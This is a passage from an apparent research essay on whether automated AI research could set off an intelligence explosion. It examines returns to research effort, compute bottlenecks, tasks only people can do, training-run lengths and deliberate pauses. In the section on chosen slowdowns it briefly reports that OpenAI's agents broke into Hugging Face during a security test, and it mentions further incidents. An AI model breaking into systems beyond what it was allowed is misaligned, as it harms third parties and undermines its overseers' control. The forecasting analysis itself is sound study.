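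The earlier hiring-freeze example used a λ of 1 and a β of 0.67, which gives an r of 1.5. The same values that sharply slow progress with a fixed human workforce make it accelerate with automated researchers.

### How soon progress could be ten times faster

The growth rate itself grows at the rate (λ − β) × g², so

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − (λ − β) × g₀ × t)

where g₀ is the growth rate when AI takes over the research. Since λ − β equals β(r − 1), the time until progress is ten times as fast is

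t = 0.9 / (β × (r − 1) × g₀)

Suppose λ is 1, r is 1.5 and efficiency initially grows sixfold a year. Then g₀ is ln 6, or 1.79, β is 0.67, and t is about 1.5 years. The table shows how t changes with r.

| r | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Gain in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5.5 years | 100 billion-fold |
| 1.2 | 3.0 years | 1 million-fold |
| 1.5 | 1.5 years | 1,000-fold |
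| 1.9 | 1.1 years | 130-fold |
| 3 | 9 months | 30-fold |

An r slightly above 1 would hardly produce an explosion. At an r of 1.1, efficiency would have to improve 100 billion-fold before the pace of improvement rose tenfold, and efficiency might reach a physical limit first.

Chan and colleagues get a result similar to the one in the example where r is 1.5. They average estimates from three fields of AI research, which gives a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and an r of about 1.4. They start from a doubling of efficiency every 4.5 months, or 6.3-fold growth a year, and find that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. Their figure is longer than the formula's 15 months because they let the first doubling take the full 4.5 months, even though growth would already be speeding up.

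They explicitly assume that AI does all the research, that neither compute nor data holds it back, and that r stays constant. They also assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to efficiency. That is reasonable if better software lets each AI system run on less compute, but they call it potentially questionable if the gains instead make systems more capable.

The λ of 1.40 is also questionable. It implies that doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually expect some duplicated work and a λ of 1 or less. If λ is 0.75 and r stays at 1.4, the wait for a tenfold speed-up grows from 15 months to 28. With Chan and colleagues' own λ and β, starting from threefold yearly growth instead of 6.3-fold makes the wait about 25 months. r determines whether progress accelerates, but λ and the starting pace matter as much as r for how soon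 anyone would notice.

Automated research could also start at a much faster pace than today's, because the automated workforce might be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one set of tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would be equivalent to a day's work by 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way.

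This assumes that an expert-level AI system costs no more to run than today's models. Forethought warns that the first such systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case 10 million of them would do the work of only a few thousand people. It guesses that full automation would shorten the doubling time of AI software from about six months to one or two months. If the doubling time were one month and r were 1.5, progress would become another ten times faster within four months.

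### Estimates of r

When efficiency grows at a steady rate, r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Researchers can estimate r before AI automates any research by counting how many times a technology's performance has doubled for each doubling of the work that went into it.

Shulman applied this method to computer chips in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel. In the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, the computing power that a dollar could buy rose about a million-fold, or 20 doublings, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Performance therefore doubled four to five times for each doubling of effort. If AI had done the engineers' work, each doubling of performance would have doubled the workforce, and only a fraction of that increase would have been needed to keep up with harder problems. Shulman thinks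 the ratio is somewhat lower now that Moore's law is slowing.

However, chips are a weak guide to software. Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort includes spending on equipment, so r for labour alone is lower than the chip figures imply. The history of chips still shows that research getting harder doesn't by itself rule out acceleration.

Forethought relies mainly on software. An Epoch AI study of image recognition, where efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, put r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The same kind of analysis has given very different results in other fields:

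| Technology | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method of planning and scheduling) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical constraints | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |
| Graphics processors, 2006–2022 | About 5 |

The figure for algorithms in general is a median improvement of 28% a year divided by 7% yearly growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. Forethought advises readers to be very skeptical of it.

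Forethought then adjusts the software estimates. Counting gains from methods applied after training, such as fine-tuning, might raise r by up to a factor of two. Counting new capabilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again. This gives a best guess of 1 to 4. But compute for experiments kept growing in all these fields, and without that growth researchers might have found much less. For a fixed stock of chips, Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2. These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and they change r by more than most of the estimates differ from 1.

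Chan and colleagues averaged estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals for the three fields are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill say the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

Research effort is hard to count. Ho and Whitfill use the number of people who have published papers in a field. If people in neighbouring fields also contributed, and that group grew at a different rate, the estimate of r is wrong. Estimates of r also depend heavily on which of the earlier estimates of efficiency growth is used. If research labour doubles every year, Patel and Han's 1.57-fold yearly gain in efficiency implies an r of 0.65, the usual threefold gain implies 1.6 and Epoch AI's tenfold gain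 implies 3.3.

Chan and colleagues list further problems. The estimates measure how much the cost of training a model falls, but the size of an automated workforce depends on the cost of running one. Economists have tested the equation on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year, and it may not hold at a hundred times that speed. Other errors would make the estimates understate acceleration. If a few brilliant researchers achieve more than any number of mediocre ones, better AI would add more research capacity than a simple count of researchers suggests.

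Together, the estimates make it plausible that r is above 1 while compute is growing. They are much less informative about a fixed stock of chips, the case that matters for a software-driven intelligence explosion, because nobody has observed AI research without growing compute.

### Before AI does all the research

AI is taking over research gradually, so progress could start to accelerate before full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strongly AI progress must feed back into research for the acceleration to sustain itself. Acceleration is self-sustaining if AI capabilities improve faster and faster without any growth in human labour or compute.

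They measure each link in the process by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. Their basic model has two feedback loops. In the self-feedback loop, existing efficiency directly affects how much new efficiency researchers find. In the core loop, higher efficiency produces more capable AI, which then finds improvements faster. The strength of the core loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Adding the two loops gives the total elasticity, and progress accelerates if the total is above 1:

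total elasticity = self-feedback loop + core loop

With a β of 0.67, the self-feedback loop has a strength of 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, so the core loop needs a strength above 0.67 to bring their combined strength above 1. Under full automation with a λ of 1, the core loop has a strength of 1, and the combined strength is 1.33. If AI helped with only part of the work, and a 1% gain in efficiency raised total research effort by 0.4%, the combined strength would be 0.73. Progress would then depend on companies continuing to add people and chips.

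Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points, and that efficiency and total research input have both tripled each year. From these figures, they calculate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. To meet the threshold, AI would have had to make research more than ten times as productive over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very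 likely too high, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold.

Their conclusion that the loops are not yet strong enough depends on efficiency growing threefold. If it grows tenfold, as Epoch AI estimates, the threshold falls to about 7% a point. The fourfold figure would exceed that, but a twofold gain in productivity, which is about 4% a point, would not. The present evidence therefore favours their conclusion, but only if Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them or efficiency grows more slowly than Epoch AI estimates.

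A feedback loop can matter well before it reaches the threshold. At 9%, when the threshold is 15%, each improvement leads to further improvements a little over half as large, which lead to more in turn. Together, they eventually make progress about 2.3 times as fast as the same growth in people and chips would alone. At 4%, the factor is about 1.4.

The loops also appear to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and that the amount of research companies report AI doing has risen steeply. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Citing this work, Chan and colleagues conclude that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

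Crossing this threshold might produce only a temporary spurt of progress. Suppose half of a model's computation comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. Even if AI eliminated all the computation in the first half, the model would become only twice as efficient. Some parts of the software also have little room for improvement. If a program already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, research can at most double its speed on that chip.

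METR found something similar in a small experiment in which AI systems tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The systems found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per attempt. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns diminished less as spending rose. The test covers one narrow task, so it is weak evidence about research as a whole, but it is direct evidence that adding automated labour can bring rapidly diminishing returns.

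### Software, chip design and chip production

AI could also improve chips or help make more of them. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, which differ greatly in how long an improvement takes to add research capacity.

| Loop | What AI does | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better algorithms, data and methods | Almost none for some methods, months if a model needs new training |
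| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways to make them | A year or two for each new design, then only as new chips replace or join old ones |
| Chip production | Builds more chips, eventually with robots | Two to five years for a new factory at today's pace |

Shulman told Patel that the software loop matters most because companies can use a better algorithm immediately on every chip they own, while a better chip design only helps chips made afterwards. He thinks that if Nvidia had the equivalent of a million designers instead of over 10,000, it could quickly find the improvements possible with TSMC's existing processes, but TSMC would still have to make the chips.

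Suppose the world's compute is growing 1.56-fold a year and designers suddenly double the performance of new chips. After a year of production, total compute would be only 36% higher than with the old design. A software improvement of the same size would double research capacity as soon as companies installed it. The chip loop may well have a higher r, but each round takes much longer.

Training time also delays software progress. At ten times today's pace, a model that took three months to train would be badly out of date before its training ended. Forethought suggests that companies would use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could make a run three times shorter and still have a 10-fold gain left for building a more capable model. They could also improve existing models without retraining them from scratch. Forethought therefore expects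 training time to delay an explosion more than prevent it. However, Chan and colleagues find no direct evidence on how much these methods can achieve.

Cunningham and colleagues also model the financing loop, in which AI revenue pays for more chips and data. Because the loops' effects add up, this one could push the total above the threshold even if automated software research fell short of it. But the financing loop would move only as fast as investment and construction, so it is less likely to compress years of progress into months.

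### How far an acceleration could run

Acceleration cannot last forever, because there is a limit to what a fixed amount of computing can do. Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude. They guess that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning and that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ to train. Software that learned as efficiently as a person would therefore need five orders of magnitude less compute. They expect a further 4 to 12 orders of magnitude from data better than what people learn from and algorithms better than those evolution found, for a total of 9 to 17.

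Their assumed training run is 200 times larger than Grok 4's. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations would leave only 2.7 orders of magnitude between AI and human learning and lower the midpoint from 13 to about 11. The part that goes beyond the brain is larger and much more speculative.

Chips have less room for improvement. Davidson and colleagues think current technology could become about 200 times as energy-efficient. Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit, sets a more distant bound. It allows at most 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, and a simple 8-bit operation needs about 10 erasures, so the limit is about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips manage about 10¹³, which leaves room for about six and a half orders of magnitude of improvement. Computers that avoid erasing information could in theory go further.

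Chip production depends on energy. According to Davidson and colleagues, AI could use a hundred times as large a share of the world's electricity as it did when they wrote, and solar power on Earth could multiply the total supply about 3,000-fold. Together these increases allow about five orders of magnitude of growth, and capturing all the sun's energy in space would add nine more. The running totals are about 13 orders of magnitude for software alone, 19 with better chips, 24 with more chips on Earth and 33 with solar power in space. Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note and set aside regulation and other human limits, which could slow progress much earlier.

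At the recent growth of about 12-fold a year, 13 orders of magnitude would be roughly 12 years of progress. Shulman's two upper marks of 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ operations are 3.3 and 8.3 orders of magnitude above Grok 4, so software could in principle reach both in effective compute without new chips.

As software approached its limit, r would fall, and progress would start to slow once r dropped below 1. Forethought argues that the limit is probably far above the first AI systems able to do all AI research, since nothing suggests that human intelligence is close to the best possible. But r could fall below 1 long before software reached the limit. Suppose r starts at 1.5 and declines evenly to zero over 13 orders of magnitude of software progress, with λ at 1 and efficiency initially growing sixfold a year. Progress would peak after about two years at 6.6 times its starting pace, and would return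 to its starting pace after three and a third years. By then, software would have advanced as much as it would in almost ten years of steady sixfold growth.

Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* also forecasts a large but limited acceleration. It gives a probability of about 60% that full automation would compress more than three years of total AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten years of progress into the same time. Its model keeps compute constant and assumes that software has produced half of recent progress, so three years of total progress would take about six years' worth of software advances.

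A 12-fold gain each year compounds to about 1,700-fold in three years and nearly 11 orders of magnitude in ten, which is close to the estimated limit for software. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold gain might mean 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each considerably more capable and thinking four times as fast. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and doesn't put much faith in the specific numbers.

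## Whether scarce compute and human-only tasks would stop the acceleration

Automated researchers would still have to test their ideas on chips. Better software lets the same chips run more researchers, but it doesn't add chips for their experiments. The shortage that would slow ordinary AI progress could therefore also keep automated research from speeding itself up. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while final training runs took 10%.

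### How far extra researchers can go on the same chips

The answer depends on how well research labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula in which compute for experiments, E, and research labour, L, together produce research effort, F:

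F = (w × E^ρ + (1 − w) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here w is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. If E and L are measured as multiples of their present amounts, F starts at 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = E^w × L^(1−w).

If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as the number of researchers grows. F therefore approaches a ceiling of w^(1/ρ) × E, which adding researchers cannot raise. The table shows research effort when compute stays fixed and both inputs have equal weight.

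| Elasticity | Twice as many researchers | 100 times as many | A million times as many | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | 250,000 | None |

The ceilings also depend on the weights. If compute has a weight of a quarter instead of a half, the ceilings rise from 2 and 16 to 4 and 256.

If research effort has a ceiling, progress jumps once and then slows as ideas get harder to find. Suppose software efficiency has been tripling every year, λ is 1 and β is 0.67, and automated researchers then raise research effort overnight to a ceiling of 16 times its old level. Efficiency would improve about 45-fold in the first year, which is three and a half years of progress at the old pace. By the end of that year, it would be growing only about fourfold a year. With a ceiling of 2, the first-year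 gain would be less than fourfold. A high ceiling therefore allows a short intelligence explosion, but not a self-sustaining one.

If σ is below 1, acceleration can continue only if ideas get easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion too. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, the returns to research effort, r, must be above 2 for acceleration to continue. The usual threshold of r > 1 applies only if σ is above 1.

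### Opposite estimates from the same four companies

Researchers can try to measure whether σ is above or below 1. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Companies that want to keep costs down respond by using more compute per employee. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee should rise by σ%, so σ can be estimated from the size of the response. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, more researchers could largely make up for a lack of chips.

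Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training runs. Those runs have grown so much that the cost of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, yet companies have kept shifting their spending from staff to compute. This suggests that they can't easily replace these experiments with people. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

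The data are too weak to show which version is right. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that it was nine times training compute, or 27 times what they assumed, though the two sources may define research differently. An error that stayed the same every year wouldn't affect the results, but a ratio that changed over time could distort both estimates. The second would be distorted most, because assuming a constant ratio there amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

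Even the first estimate is less certain than its standard error suggests. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. Calculating compute prices differently gives 0.89. But even an elasticity of 0.89 would take a long time to hold research back much, because with equal weights the ceiling would be more than 300 times present effort.

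### Whether small experiments are enough

The two estimates differ because they make different assumptions about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs. DeepMind found its rule for balancing model size and data this way. But small runs would have understated the value of the Transformer, because that value grew with scale.

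If researchers can learn just as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, a company can run a thousand useful experiments with the compute that one used to take. A fixed advantage like this doesn't remove the ceiling, because it multiplies the number of experiments today and later by the same factor. To remove it, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments. Automated researchers might manage that, since they could spend far more time than people do designing each experiment and deciding which ones to run.

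A shortage of training compute could also limit the gains from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an improved algorithm raises capabilities only while a company has enough training compute to exploit it. In that case, if the number of chips stayed fixed, capabilities would eventually stop rising however good the algorithms became. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that today's algorithms may favour large scale because companies have been expecting more and more compute. Researchers have had little reason to look for methods that get the most out of a constant amount, and a long chip shortage would give them a reason to do so.

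A shortage would also stop the largest training runs from growing. The same chips could then run as many large experiments each year as before, so human researchers would not run short of experiments. But if σ is close to zero, the number of experiments would also limit millions of automated researchers, and they would work no faster than the people they replaced.

Companies could settle much of this by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues propose such experiments and, as a cheaper substitute, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The managers' answers could reveal an elasticity near zero but would be much less useful for telling 0.5 from 2. As the table shows, doubling the researchers raises effort by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, and few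 managers could guess that precisely. With 100 times as many researchers, effort would rise 2-fold or 30-fold. Companies can't hire that many people for a test, but they could give some teams 100 times as many AI agents while holding their compute for experiments constant. This is the most promising test, provided that the agents can do most of a researcher's work.

### Tasks that only people can do

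Tasks that AI still can't do could also slow research. Suppose AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the rest. If every project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, research can become at most ten times as fast. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such limiting tasks "weak links" in the title of a 2026 paper on automation and growth. For the same reason, Charles Jones, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones had earlier stressed full automation as the condition for explosive economic growth.

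It isn't obvious which research tasks will stay human. In an Anthropic comparison cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the company's Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. So "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, may not stay human, as people often suggest it will. Debugging seems harder to automate for now. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

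A weak link doesn't have to disappear for progress to accelerate. It may be enough for the human share of the work to keep shrinking quickly, as Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He separates two ways in which AI can get better at research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. With a fixed human workforce and fixed chips, research effort can't exceed either of these limits:

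human researchers + AI researchers

human researchers × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ now measures how easily more work on one research task can make up for less work on another. If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is zero, effort can rise tenfold, as in the simple example. If σ is instead 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, effort can rise about 370-fold.

Efficiency gains let the same chips run more AI researchers, but tasks that only humans can do eventually limit how much those researchers can do. Capability gains reduce the number of human-only tasks, but on their own they only spread the same AI workforce over more work. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both kinds of gain. Each doubling of cumulative research input must more than double both the effective number of AI researchers and the limit set by human-only tasks.

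Tadepalli estimates the number of doublings at 1.07 for AI researchers and 3.45 for the human limit. The 1.07 is an ordinary estimate of r. It is the annual log growth rate of AI efficiency (0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year) divided by that of research staff (0.86, or about 2.4-fold).

For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon and the time people need for 96 of its test tasks. He assumes that research work has a similar mix of long and short tasks, which implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work AI couldn't do before. He counts only the 46% of time-horizon growth that comes from better algorithms, because compute is fixed in his model.

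Both results are very uncertain. The 95% ranges run from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs and counted how often each condition held:

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
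| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

He chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence, so he emphasises that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, more than learning all the other inputs combined.

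The capability estimate depends on METR's tasks resembling AI research. Taken literally, it implies that AI progressing from eight-hour to month-long tasks would automate about 98% of the remaining human work. That figure would be far too high if AI kept failing at some short but essential tasks, such as noticing that an experiment measured the wrong thing. But the model may also understate what superhuman research judgement could do, because it treats AI that becomes better than any person at a task as only more efficient at it.

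A larger problem with the efficiency estimate is that Tadepalli leaves out compute for experiments. The best estimate, 1.07, is so close to 1 that even a moderate need for experiments would prevent acceleration. For example, if labour and compute for experiments had equal weights and an elasticity of 1, the estimate would fall to about 0.53 or less.

Anthropic has data that could replace some of these assumptions. It has sorted its research work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only the totals. If it released the categories and repeated the ratings every few months, outsiders could see how fast the human share of the work is shrinking and which tasks people still do.

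### Automating hardware research too

The case for acceleration gets stronger if AI also improves chips. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek modelled software and hardware research together in a 2026 paper. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper found that automating both fast enough could in principle set off an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

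Better hardware raises the ceiling on research effort. With σ below 1 and abundant automated researchers, doubling the compute for experiments doubles that ceiling. But new chip designs reach data centres slowly, so joint automation could sustain an acceleration over several years and still do little to restart a software-driven explosion that had stalled after a few months. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would slow progress. Chipmakers would be the best source of data on hardware, because they know how the time between an idea and a finished chip divides between design and manufacturing.

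### Training runs that take months

Long training runs are the main example of work that takes time no matter how many researchers there are. If each generation of models takes three months of research followed by three months of training, even instant research would only double the pace of new generations.

If new generations arrive slowly, larger improvements between them could make up for it. Suppose efficiency has been tripling every year and progress becomes ten times as fast. With four generations a year, each would have to be about 16 times as efficient as the last. That is a huge step, but the length of the training runs doesn't rule it out.

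Companies would also have good reason to shorten the runs, as Forethought expects them to. A run that has to end on a certain date gets more compute if it starts earlier, but it also starts with older algorithms. With a fixed number of chips, the effective compute of a run that lasts T years is proportional to

T × e^(−g × T)

where g is the growth rate of efficiency. This is highest when T = 1/g. If efficiency triples each year, g is 1.1 and the best length is about 11 months. At ten times that pace, it is about 33 days. Such a run would get a little over a third of the compute of a three-month run, and about five weeks of progress at the new pace would make up the difference. Training time therefore doesn't set a fixed speed limit, although very short runs might miss problems that appear only late in long ones.

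We don't yet know how much time companies could save by improving existing models instead of training new ones. Developers could help answer this by reporting how much of each new model's improvement came from a fresh training run and how much from further training of an older model. If most of it came from further training, long training runs would be a minor obstacle to acceleration.

### Lambert's brakes inside the laboratories

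In the 2025 Interconnects essay *State of play of AI progress*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives a more practical account of what would slow automated research. He was responding to *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI eventually makes AI research at least 100 times as fast. Lambert considers a speedup that large very unlikely within a few years.

One of Lambert's reasons is that compute is scarce even inside the richest companies. He doubts that they would give billions of dollars' worth of it to automated researchers when they can use it for fairly certain improvements to their next model. They also need chips to serve customers. Meta used only 16,000 of its 400,000 GPUs to train Llama 3. He argues that if a little more research compute brought extremely rapid progress, companies would prioritize research over serving customers.

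Lambert also thinks AI research is much messier than the problems on which AI does best. Researchers look through data, develop intuitions and sometimes commit to a large training run on a hunch. When he and others trained a model called Tülu 3, a small set of artificial examples meant to teach it to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that nobody could have made by steadily improving a score. AI systems that optimise narrow scores might make training more efficient without ever proposing something as new as GPT-3 or the first reasoning models.

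A commenter on Interconnects who expects a rapid explosion replies that *AI 2027* already allows for much of this. In that forecast, automating all the programming makes research only about five times as fast, and the commenter would guess three. Research speeds up more only after AI can beat the best people at every part of it, including the messy work with data. *AI 2027* assumes that unaided human researchers would need about five years to get from the first stage to the second. Even then, the equivalent of 8 million workers makes research only about 25 times as fast. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how long AI takes to learn the messy parts.

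Developments since 2025 count against Lambert's view of how companies would use their chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, so some of the growth reflects a tiny base, but OpenAI clearly thinks automated work is worth scarce compute. A fall in the share of compute going to research wouldn't prove Lambert right either, because a company that serves more customers today can buy more chips for research next year.

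Lambert's point about messy research has held up better, because the clearest successes of AI systems doing research are still on problems with a score to improve. Companies could test it by tracing the main improvements in each new model back to the person or AI system that first proposed them. If AI systems were producing a growing share of both the unexpected ideas and the faster code, little of Lambert's objection would remain except the shortage of chips.

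## The possible outcomes and the measurements that would tell them apart

Besides the acceleration or slowdown considered in the argument from scarce inputs, AI capabilities could keep improving at their old pace for years, or slow down first and accelerate later. They could also accelerate in some fields and barely improve in others.

### Five paths

The fastest path is an early acceleration, in which AI takes over enough AI research while compute is still growing quickly. The timing would be tight, because chip supply is likely to start holding back growth in 2028. 80,000 Hours extrapolates time horizons at 80% reliability from three hours in September 2026 to about a month in that same year. It cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that AI tools have made programmers at AI companies about twice as productive, which would rise to 20 times as productive in 2028 if the trend continues.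 In the group's modelling, that multiple would speed up research enough to noticeably accelerate AI progress.

AI might instead only make up for the scarcity, so that the old trend continues. A rough calculation shows how much AI would have to help. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, fourfold yearly growth in training compute and threefold yearly growth in efficiency should together add about 16 points a year, close to the recent 14. Now suppose growth in training compute falls to 1.56-fold a year.

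| Yearly growth in efficiency after the slowdown | Yearly rise in the index |
|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (slows in proportion to compute) | 5 points |
| 3-fold (unchanged) | 10 points |
| 7.7-fold | 16 points |

To keep the old pace, researchers would have to increase efficiency by almost twice as many orders of magnitude each year as before. They would be unlikely to match that pace exactly, but annual growth between fivefold and tenfold would give 13 to 18 points a year, which would look much like the old trend.

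If progress slows gradually, AI helps too little to make up for scarcer compute, and advanced AI arrives in the 2030s. 80,000 Hours' medium scenario starts this way. Todd still expects an automated coder (a system that can do a programmer's whole job) in the early 2030s if AI is already close to transformative by 2029.

A slowdown could also end in a later acceleration. The stock of chips would still grow, though more slowly, and AI would keep improving, so automated research could pass the threshold for accelerating itself some years late. Companies would then have more chips, and could run more automated researchers than they could have earlier. Todd thinks AI might go from an automated coder to outperforming human experts within about a year, or take three to ten years.

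The slowest path is a long plateau. AI gets much better at clearly defined tasks but can't do the long, loosely defined work that new science and faster economic growth depend on. If the economy can't produce enough compute to get past this point, Todd expects a lot of automation in a world that otherwise looks fairly normal for decades.

Algorithmic progress could accelerate while AI's abilities in most other work plateau. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for most other work. Broad capabilities accelerate along with algorithms only if the total elasticity of the feedback loops stays above 1 after adding a term for how the benefit of better algorithms to broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve.

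In the earlier example of full automation, the total elasticity was 1.33. If every 1% gain in efficiency weakened the benefit by 0.5%, the sum would be 1.33 − 0.5 = 0.83. Algorithms would then improve faster and faster while progress in most other work slowed. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### Slowdowns that people choose

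Companies or governments could also slow AI down on purpose, and in 2026 some companies briefly did. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI later paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

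In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after further incidents, the Associated Press reported. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

Short pauses hardly affect the trend. If the capability index normally rises 14 points a year, a two-week pause reduces its growth by about half a point. Withholding finished models matters more, because outsiders can usually test only what companies release. If every company held back its best models for six months, the index would rise only about 7 points that year, half the usual amount, even if the unreleased models kept improving.

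The number of installed chips can help distinguish a chosen slowdown from a shortage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI during which the compute stock keeps doubling every six months. After a one-year pause, a company restarts with four times the compute, which doubles its pace of progress in the model. A company held back by a chip shortage would not have this stockpile, so its progress would not rebound in the same way.

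Competitors' progress could also help distinguish a pause from a chip shortage, because a shortage would slow both the leader and its rivals. In Gan's example, which uses illustrative numbers, a rival six months behind catches up with a paused leader in about a year. These signs would be less reliable during a long pause, because companies without new models to sell might stop buying chips.

Growing compute also makes a pause harder to sustain. If two countries agree to stop, more chips let either secretly pull ahead sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, the monitoring needed to prevent cheating costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months.

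A war could slow AI down without anyone intending it. 80,000 Hours notes that an invasion of Taiwan would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories and halt the supply of AI chips. Progress could continue for a while on installed chips, and new American factories might restore some supply within a couple of years. Such a slowdown would be evidence of how much AI depends on chips, but not of how far chip supply could have grown in peacetime.

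### How likely each outcome is

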